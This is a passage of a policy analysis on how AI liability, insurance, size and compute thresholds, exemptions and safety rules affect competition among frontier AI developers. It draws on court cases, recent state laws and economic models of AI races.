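A lawsuit costs money even when the defendant wins. If the defense costs $3 million, a startup with $10 million in sales spends 30% of its sales on it, while a company with $25 billion in sales spends 0.012%. The large company can also self-insure, setting aside its own money for losses instead of buying a policy. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement it agreed to, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement was 5% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February 2026, but it would have bankrupted the startup.

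The same filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If banks came to expect this promise from every supplier, a startup could sign it, but nobody would believe it could pay.

Negligence can also favour incumbents because courts often consider industry practice when they decide what care is reasonable. If the leading companies spend $20 million testing each model, a jury may think that a startup that spent $3 million was careless, even if the extra tests would have found nothing.

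Which of these effects is stronger depends on how the risk of an accident grows with a firm's size, as *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) shows. The table uses the same $10 billion accident to compare two kinds of risk.

| Expected liability per year | Startup: $50 million in assets, $10 million in sales | Incumbent: can pay in full, $25 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|
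| Each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, however many people use it | $50,000 (0.5% of sales) | $10 million (0.04% of sales) |
| The chance is 1 in a million for every $10 million of sales | $50 (0.0005% of sales) | $25 million (0.1% of sales) |

The incumbent has the advantage in the first case, even though it expects to pay 200 times as much, because it can spread the cost over far more sales. The startup has the advantage in the second. The largest dangers from frontier models look more like the first case, because someone who steals a model and uses it to design a virus needs only one copy. Bad medical advice looks more like the second, since more users mean more mistakes.

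### What happened in hazardous industries

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that the plant polluted the surrounding area and the James River, and that the government fined the small company $3.8 million. By then the company was worth $32, and it never paid the fine.

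Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when companies' potential liability to their workers rose sharply. They measured each industry's hazard by how often its workers were exposed to known or suspected carcinogens, and found that small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a significantly higher rate. They suggest that large firms were moving dangerous work into separate companies. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing this liability kept less of their production in-house, but they used the same data, so their study is not independent confirmation.

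Oil shipping seems to fit the pattern. A 1990 law effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, and some shippers prepared to put each tanker in its own company. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of those eleven years came before the law, so the law can't explain the whole increase.

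Evidence from toxic spills is more mixed. Alberini and Austin compared states between 1987 and 1995, when the number with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which at first hid its effect. After allowing for this, they found strict liability made spills less severe. The later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

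None of this shows that liability would produce more competition in AI. The small company that made Kepone was Allied Chemical's contractor, not its rival. OpenAI could similarly pay a small company to run a risky experiment without that company becoming a competing supplier of frontier models.

Medical implants provide evidence that liability can discourage new products. Vitek, a small Texas company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after the implants failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. DuPont won most of the cases, but large suppliers became unwilling to sell materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared the change in implant innovation after suppliers' liability risk rose with the change in fields the lawsuits didn't affect. Innovation in implants fell substantially.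 Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not change significantly, presumably because suppliers had many other customers.

Lawsuits can also affect companies that haven't been sued. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo matched lawsuits against leading device makers with those firms' new products. Both the defendants and other firms selling the same type of device became less likely to introduce new ones, though they kept patenting at the same rate. Because the study covers leading firms, it doesn't show whether startups filled the gap or also stayed out of the market.

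### Insurance closes the gap and creates a cost

A government can make judgment-proof firms bear more of the risk by requiring insurance. Full cover for the $10 billion accident costs $10 million a year at an actuarially fair price, which is one equal to the expected loss. If the insurer can check whether the startup has bought the $1 million safeguard, it can cut the premium by $5 million for doing so, which gives the startup a good reason to buy it. If the insurer can't check, the startup pays the same premium with or without the safeguard, and may take even less care than before because it no longer stands to lose its own assets.

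The premium is a heavy cost for an entrant. The startup from earlier sections spends $200 million on training and expects to earn $240 million. If its model stays on sale for two years, fair premiums take $20 million of its $40 million profit. Insurers also charge for their expenses and for uncertainty, and a 50% markup to cover these would raise the total to $30 million.

An incumbent may avoid the markup entirely. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses the usual rule, under which a firm can meet the requirement with its own assets and insure only the shortfall. OpenAI could therefore keep the $5 million a year that the startup pays above the expected loss. That $5 million is a barrier to entry even on Stigler's narrow definition.

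Shavell (2005) concludes that the best insurance requirement may well be for less than full coverage. Some firms would produce benefits greater than the expected harm but couldn't afford the premium, such as startups that have no revenue until they start operating. Requiring $10 billion in assets without the option of insurance would be worse, since it would exclude every firm that could pay for the expected harm but not for the accident itself.

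### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The filings don't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most insurance brokers' clients had not checked their policies for them.

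Older insurance policies that don't mention AI may still cover losses it causes, and a few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said that the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sold it. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

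These limits restrict what a compulsory insurance law could achieve today. If Congress required $10 billion of cover, no startup could buy it, and only companies with $10 billion of their own could operate. A $50 million requirement would be practical, but the insurance and all of the startup's assets would together cover only 1% of the harm in the example. The fair price of that cover would be $50,000 a year, which would cost entrants little and give them little reason to be more careful.

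Insurers have few past losses to estimate the risk from. An insurer that thinks the chance of the accident is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 could put the fair price of full cover anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Incumbents can narrow that range with years of records from millions of users, which a new company doesn't have.

Applying for cover has a fixed cost too. In the Help Net Security interview *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says underwriters now ask for model cards, test results and records of human oversight. A startup that has none of these must produce them, and a careless answer can later give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. Halbreich also says that after a merger, neither company's policy may cover a claim, because the old policy excludes it if some of the conduct happened after the deal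 and the new one excludes it if some happened before. Many startups hope to sell to a larger company, and this gap could lower the price they get.

Some industry officials want the federal government to cover the largest losses, and nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, every reactor's owner contributes to a shared fund. An AI fund with equal contributions would charge a startup as much as Google. Contributions based on sales or computing power would cost entrants less, but they might undercharge a small company with a dangerous model.

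### When a stranger modifies the weights

An open-weight developer could face lawsuits over modified versions of its model that it has never seen. If someone downloads the model, removes its safety training and uses the result in a cyberattack, should the original developer pay for the damage?

Older product cases differ on whether a manufacturer is liable after someone else alters a product's safety features. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible because the buyer had substantially modified the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where somebody had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the danger of doing so. Courts in some other states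 ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change, and every open-weight developer can foresee that someone will try to remove its model's safeguards.

A rule that always held the original developer responsible would deter some companies much more than others. Suppose 10,000 people modify a model, and each modified copy has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing the $10 billion accident. Together the copies create the same $10 million of expected annual harm as before. Meta would be liable for all of it while earning nothing from the copies, and might decide to keep its next model closed. A startup with $50 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be at most $50,000 a year. An American court might struggle to collect anything from DeepSeek.

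The rule would therefore discourage the publishers best able to compensate victims, much as the lawsuits over jaw implants discouraged DuPont. Startups and universities that build on Meta's weights would lose a supplier even if no one sued them.

If only the modifier were liable, victims could recover little from, say, a student with $5,000 in the bank, and the original developer would have no legal reason to make its safeguards harder to remove.

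California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a model's original developer to take reasonable care over modified versions unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. At the computing prices used earlier, that many operations would cost about $42 million, so the original developer would have remained partly responsible for almost every modified version. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead treat a company that deploys a substantially modified AI system as its developer.

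A negligence rule could reduce the deterrent if it made clear what care a developer must take before release. As estimated earlier, fifty attempts to remove a model's safeguards would cost $500,000 in computing. A developer that made those attempts and fixed the problems it found could reasonably expect to win in court. Under strict liability, it could still have to pay damages despite having taken that care.

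Compulsory insurance would be harder to apply to open-weight models. Bloomberg Law notes that some AI insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such policies would not cover a version modified by a stranger. If the law required cover for all modified copies and no insurer would sell it, only companies rich enough to self-insure could publish weights.

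### Universities

Unlike a judgment-proof startup, a private university such as Stanford could pay heavy damages out of its endowment, but it usually earns nothing from a model that its researchers give away. If its lawyers think that publishing a model carries even $50,000 of expected liability, they may refuse permission for a project that cost $200,000. A small company with the same model would be more willing to accept the risk, because it could profit from the model and would have less to lose.

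Strict product liability in most states applies only to those in the business of selling the product, so a university that gave its model weights away might escape it, though negligence law would still apply. Many state universities have some immunity from lawsuits, but the University of Washington has less than most because Washington State has broadly agreed to be sued as if it were a private party.

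Academic research would suffer most if a university's existing policy excluded AI. The university would then have to buy separate cover or risk its own money, and a laboratory with a fixed grant has no sales from which to recover the premium.

### What needs an act of Congress

An agency could not choose liability in place of a licence on its own, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that an agency's rule cannot create a private right to sue that Congress has not created. Compulsory insurance also needs a statute. Katzman explains in *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* that the Environmental Protection Agency can make companies that handle hazardous waste show that they could pay for damage because two acts of Congress require it.

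| Measure | Who could create it |
|---|---|
| A federal right to sue developers, as in the CLAIM Act draft and the AI LEAD Act | Congress |
| Compulsory insurance for all developers | Congress or a state legislature, which could let an agency set the amount |
| A federal fund for the largest losses | Congress |
| A safety standard that courts could use as evidence of reasonable care | An agency that already has legal power over the subject |
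| Insurance for companies selling AI to the government | Federal agencies, through their contracts |

Congress could also reduce liability, as it did in 1996 with Section 230, which shielded earlier internet startups from most lawsuits over what their users posted. According to a Moody's report cited by Hindustan Times, the law may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content.

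States can set their own AI liability rules without waiting for Congress. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have gone further by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

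Judges can extend liability without a new statute. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot startup. The judge also let her pursue Google, which she said had supplied part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much of the harm Google, which is much richer than the startup, should pay for.

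## Size thresholds, exemptions and shared services that lower entry costs

A rule costs an entrant very little if it applies only to companies many times its size. Lawmakers who want to protect entrants can exempt them from a rule or make it cheaper for them to comply. An exemption is simpler, but it loses whatever safety the rule would have produced at the exempt companies, and it gives growing companies a reason to stay small.

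### Whom the current laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer has much heavier duties if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

By the estimates in earlier sections, a startup under the revenue threshold saves up to about $1.3 million a year, because it writes a short model report instead of a full set of documents and needs no Illinois audit. That is less than 1% of a $200 million training budget. If the same threshold exempted the startup from a 90-day licensing review, the startup would save $23 million.

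California's threshold was originally $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised it in response to opponents of SB 53 and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Under the final text, which AGORA reproduces, a state department must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

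Regardless of the developer's revenue, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That much computing would cost about $14 million at the prices used earlier, compared with $140 million for the American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and how many businesses use it.

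A third kind of threshold applies to the developer as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing advanced general-purpose AI.

The table applies these thresholds to three hypothetical developers, each of which trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it in all four places:

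- The startup has raised $2 billion, spends $600 million a year on research and has sold nothing.
- The open-weight developer belongs to a company that earns $100 billion a year and spends $5 billion on AI research.
- The university consortium is a separate non-profit with a budget of $400 million a year. Stanford, Columbia and two other private universities run it with equal votes.

"Basic duties" means publishing the short model report, reporting serious incidents and making no misleading claims about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, but not New York, it also includes protecting whistleblowers.

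| Law or proposal | Threshold | Startup | Open-weight developer | University consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Basic duties | All duties, including registration and fees | Probably basic duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Basic duties | All duties, including registration, fees and, from 2028, yearly audits | Basic duties |
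| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties | None if the model is solely for scientific research |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The startup's position differs most between the American states and the EU. The states can't fine it, but the EU could fine it up to €15 million, because the Act caps fines for these models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. The open-weight developer has the full duties everywhere, even if it gives its models away, because the states count its parent's revenue and the EU's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

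Whether the consortium counts as a large developer depends on who legally trains the model. No single university controls the non-profit, so the universities' revenues probably don't count. If Stanford trained the same model itself, its own revenue would make it a large developer in all three states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York, which would cover Columbia but not Stanford. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's own research consortium, by name. Morrison Foerster notes that California has no academic exemption.

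Size thresholds may not apply to researchers who modify someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. A student who downloads a large model and fine-tunes it for half an hour does not meet that definition. The wording that the Illinois General Assembly published is less clear. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The student could still argue that she used only half an hour's worth of computing power, but the California wording gives her more certainty. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a modifier as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

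### Firms that stay below the line

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms just below that size, and fewer above it, than would be expected without the laws. They estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the country at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

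Some listed American companies also keep themselves below regulatory thresholds. Many disclosure and governance rules apply only when the shares held by outside investors are worth more than a certain amount. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found companies clustering below several of these thresholds, which regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the value companies gave up to stay below them, they estimated that the rules together cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. This cost explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies.

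Both studies show that firms respond to thresholds, and the response should be larger when crossing one is expensive. But neither percentage is a good guide to the size of the effect in AI. The French loss is for an entire economy, and the American estimate measures what managers will pay to avoid a rule, which may partly reflect their dislike of outside scrutiny.

Under the Illinois law, a company that crosses $500 million in revenue would take on about $1.3 million a year in audits and paperwork. If a third of each extra dollar of sales is margin, about $4 million in extra sales would cover that, a small amount for a fast-growing AI company. If crossing the threshold instead meant a 90-day licensing review costing $23 million, the company would need about $70 million in extra sales to cover the cost, and might hold back its growth or sell itself to a company that already had a licence.

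Compute thresholds are much easier to avoid. A startup planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could get just below the threshold by cutting the run by 10%. If doubling performance takes a thousand times the compute, as estimated earlier, the model would be only about 1% worse. The public would then lose the reports on a model almost as capable as the one originally planned.

A company might also divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such tricks in corporate, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Their reply is persuasive for subsidiaries, but less so for an investor that takes a 30% stake in an independent startup, supplies its chips and later buys a licence to its model. If the investor doesn't control the startup, the affiliate rule doesn't combine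 their revenues. Allied Chemical had a similar arrangement with the small company that made Kepone.

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by adding duties as revenue grows. If disclosure began at $100 million in revenue, audits at $500 million and continuous outside access at $5 billion, crossing any one threshold would cost a company less than crossing a single threshold that triggered all three duties. But the law would be more complicated, and a $100 million company would have to pay for disclosures that it doesn't have to make under current laws.

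### Small developers with dangerous models

Exempting small companies makes most sense when harm grows with the number of customers, as it does with bad medical advice. The case is much weaker for a model that could help someone design a virus, because the model would be equally dangerous if stolen, however much its developer earned.

An exemption may also cover judgment-proof developers, who have the least reason to be careful. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs warns that exempting small or existing firms can distort competition and reduce a rule's health and safety benefits.

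Suppose the startup's model carries $10 million of expected harm a year, as in the liability example. If a $1 million audit would remove a fifth of that risk, exempting the startup saves it $1 million but adds $2 million a year to the public's expected harm. The exemption would still be worthwhile if the audit would otherwise drive a valuable competitor out of the market, but this startup expects a $40 million profit and would stay anyway. An exemption would help competition more if the developer had a budget of $5 million, though a regulator would then need to know whether its model was less dangerous as well as cheaper.

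California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

### Regulating the developer or following the capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about compute thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also give better answers when they have more time to think, and training compute doesn't measure that improvement.

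Compute is also hard to count. A developer may restart a failed run, use one model to write training data for another, or keep training a model while customers are using it. States would have to decide whether to count that compute, and they could decide differently. A startup near a compute threshold would need lawyers and engineers to work out whether it was covered, while a company spending $200 million a year would know at once that it was below a $1 billion spending threshold.

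Other dangers have little to do with any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a bad decision in one part of the business can make every product riskier. They estimate that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems in 2025, so a regulator with a small expert staff could concentrate on them.

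The best reason to base thresholds on capability instead is that capability spreads quickly. DeepSeek reportedly trained V3 for about $5 million, compared with over $100 million for GPT-4. It then reported spending only another $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1. Both DeepSeek figures are contested, but even if they were ten times too low, such a model would fall well below a $1 billion threshold.

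V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it falls below both the European and American thresholds. Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, can make copying even cheaper. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Suppose the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon takes 10²⁷ operations to train and costs $1.4 billion. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, another developer could match it about 27 months later with less than 10²⁶ operations, for under $140 million. None of the three state laws would apply to that developer. A $1 billion spending threshold might stop covering the capability even sooner, since a company could spend $800 million a year on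 AI without ever reaching it.

None of this shows that dangerous abilities spread as fast as ordinary ones. DeepSeek matched GPT-4 on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A developer can also make its model much weaker at biology than at everything else by filtering the training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest firms would not be enough if dangerous capabilities did spread widely, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem. They still think regulating those firms would be necessary, because new dangers would probably appear first at the frontier.

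They also see a problem with making capability itself the trigger. A developer that becomes subject to regulation when it discovers that its model is dangerous has a reason not to test for danger. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring the same standard test of every developer above a low compute threshold.

Thresholds based on a developer's size and thresholds based on a model's capabilities work better together than either does alone. Rules on security, internal controls and secret models suit large developers because they concern the whole organisation. A rule about biological weapons should apply to any model that could help make one. The regulator could use what it learned from the leading developers to decide which smaller ones to cover. A startup that matched the leading models of 2026 a year later could skip the test for a given risk if those models had turned out to be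 harmless in that respect, but should have to take it if they had turned out to be dangerous, however little the startup earns.

### Fees, deadlines and safe harbours

Lawmakers can reduce what entrants above the size threshold pay, for example by scaling fees to size. If ten large developers divided a state's $5 million running costs equally, each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If they paid in proportion to revenue and together earned $1 trillion, that company would pay $2,500. Revenue is a sensible basis for sharing general running costs. It is less suitable for audits and tests, because charging a dangerous startup almost nothing means that other companies or taxpayers pay for the risk it creates.

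Extra time to comply helps with some duties. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. Postponing a $1 million audit by a year saves a company only about $130,000 if its investors want a 15% return. The bigger gain is that more auditors will be available and the first companies audited will have learned what auditors want to see. It would be a mistake to give small companies extra time to report a stolen model, since the public is at risk in the meantime. A longer deadline for officials to finish a review would hurt entrants.

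A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it takes specified steps. If a published list of tests raised the startup's chance of getting a release licence from 80% to 95%, its expected loss would become an expected profit of $26 million. The list would need an expiry date, because a model that passes every test written in 2026 could still be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw then.

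Illinois also lets developers comply with its law by following an approved federal one, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, so a startup that grew past $500 million could face both federal reporting and a separate Illinois audit.

### Research exemptions and public support

A good research exemption depends on what people do with the model as well as who trained it. An experiment inside a university puts few outsiders at risk, but if the university publishes the weights, anyone can misuse them as easily as a company's. New York's law exempts academic research but doesn't specify whether that includes publishing the weights. All three states also help researchers by not counting a model as "deployed" when a developer gives it to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it,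 which means the developer doesn't have to publish a model report. Illinois extends this to models given to outsiders for research.

States are also considering public computing clusters. SB 53 creates a 14-member group to plan one called CalCompute, ideally within the University of California, and to report by January 1, 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. An Illinois bill from February 2026 proposed a similar cluster called ILCompute, according to BillTrack50. A cluster worth $10 million a year could support fifty $200,000 fine-tuning projects but would cover only 7% of the cost of one training run at the 10²⁶ threshold, so it would help academic labs far more than startups trying to reach the frontier.

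Subsidies can also distort competition. OIRA warns that subsidised entrants may displace unsubsidised incumbents whose true costs are lower. If a startup needs $210 million to train a model and the government pays $30 million of it, the startup could undercut a rival that could train an equally good model for $200 million. Society would then spend $10 million more than it had to.

Paying only for safety work carries less of this risk. The government could give each small developer a voucher for a $1 million audit instead of an exemption. Ten vouchers would cost taxpayers $10 million, and officials would learn what was wrong with all ten models. To avoid supporting successful companies indefinitely, the government could limit the vouchers to a developer's first two models, or ask for the money back once its revenue passed $500 million.

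## Whether competition effects can change which option ranks first

Losing competitors makes a rule more expensive, but it changes the choice between two rules only when the loss is large compared with their other differences. The net benefit of an option is:

R × H − C − L

H is the harm expected from frontier models in a year without the rule, and R is the share of that harm the rule prevents. C is what developers spend to comply plus what the government spends to administer the rule. L is the net cost of lost competition, excluding transfers and compliance costs, as in the section on Circular A-4.

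If licensing ranks ahead of testing before competition effects are counted, testing overtakes it only if licensing's cost in lost competition exceeds testing's by more than that lead. For example, if licensing cost $500 million in lost competition and testing cost $480 million, a $50 million lead for licensing would survive, because the difference is only $20 million.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are in millions of dollars a year and are based on an expected harm of $1,000 million a year, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

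| Option | Harm prevented | Direct cost | Net before competition | Competition cost | Net after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 100 (10%) | 20 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| Liability | 150 (15%) | 60 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Testing | 250 (25%) | 100 | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Licensing | 400 (40%) | 200 | 200 | 120 | 80 |

Licensing leads testing by 50 before competition, but it costs 80 more in lost competition, so testing ends up first. Disclosure also overtakes liability.

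If the expected harm is ten times larger, licensing leads testing by 1,400 before counting competition effects, so the gap of 80 doesn't change the ranking. The next table varies only the expected harm.

| Expected harm, $ millions a year | First before competition | First after competition |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | No rule | No rule |
| 200 to 250 | Disclosure | No rule |
| 250 to 533 | Disclosure | Disclosure |
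| 533 to 667 | Testing | Disclosure |
| 667 to 767 | Licensing | Disclosure |
| 767 to 1,200 | Licensing | Testing |
| Over 1,200 | Licensing | Licensing |

Competition effects therefore matter most to people who think the danger is moderate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Even 5% spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, that is an expected harm of $5 billion a year, far above the level at which licensing still ranks first after competition effects are counted. Someone who expects frontier models to cause only occasional cyberattacks might put the expected harm under $500 million a year and choose disclosure with or without competition effects.

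The risk reductions are even less certain than the competition costs, because nobody has applied these rules to frontier models for long enough to measure the reductions. If expected harm is $1,000 million, licensing ranks first when it prevents more than 35% of the harm, or more than 43% once competition costs are included. If testing prevented 21% instead of 25%, its net benefit after competition costs would fall to $70 million and licensing would rank first again. If disclosure prevented 14% instead of 10%, it would rank above both. No agency could estimate these percentages to within four points.

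Errors may also affect several options at once. A release licence depends on tests, so if the tests miss most dangers, licensing will too. If testing prevented only 10% of the harm and licensing only 16%, both would cost more than they were worth, and disclosure would rank first.

### Would fewer competitors make a catastrophe less likely?

The example treats lost competition only as an economic cost. If the number of competitors also changes the chance of a catastrophe, that effect belongs in R, which the formula multiplies by the expected harm. With $10,000 million of expected harm, a one-percentage-point change in risk is worth $100 million, more than the difference in competition costs between licensing and testing.

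*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic reason to expect that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A parameter e, for "enmity", ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

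If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), as long as μ is smaller than en.

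If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Any more safety would slow the leader enough that the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake. The table sets μ and e to 1 in both versions and adds results from Gan's newer model, which uses different assumptions.

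| Competitors | Armstrong and colleagues: capabilities unknown | Armstrong and colleagues: capabilities public | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 81% |

These percentages show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts. Even the direction can change when each team knows only its own capability, because the teams that take risks are then the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

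The version with public capabilities also gives less reason to restrict entry than it first appears. A startup that ranks third doesn't change the gap between the top two, so it doesn't affect the leader's precautions. More teams raise the risk in this version only because a newcomer might be one of the top two. Most entrants that a licence would keep out are followers, about six months behind.

### Newer models of the race

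Gan's model describes a period in which AI speeds up AI research. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business. With N labs, each bears only 1/N of the expected loss its own speed adds to the industry, while it keeps all the advantage of being early. It therefore slows down only if another month of delay reduces the hazard by at least:

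Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab win, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the threshold is 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month. If the labs chose one speed together, the threshold would be 0.25 percentage points.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms shift an industry's resources from safety to speed. They conclude that consolidation can improve welfare. More money per firm always brings powerful AI sooner, but it may make the outcome safer when there are few firms. Dziuda made a direct argument for a barrier to entry, suggesting to UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and also support them.

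In the worked example, this argument could put licensing back in first place. Going from four labs to three cuts the risk in Gan's model from 81% to 75%, a relative fall of about 7%. If a licence kept out a fourth frontier lab and cut risk by the same proportion, it would prevent another $44 million of the $600 million in expected harm that remains under licensing. Licensing's net benefit would rise from $80 million to $124 million, ahead of testing's $110 million. The gain would be close to zero if the licence kept out only followers that had no influence on the leaders' speed.

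Even Gan's numbers support regulating the speed of research much more than limiting entry. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, but a common speed limit on all three lowers it to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, the risk is still 57%. Of the four options, only a licence for training runs could easily regulate speed.

Gan took the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25%, the common limit removes 21 percentage points instead of 69.

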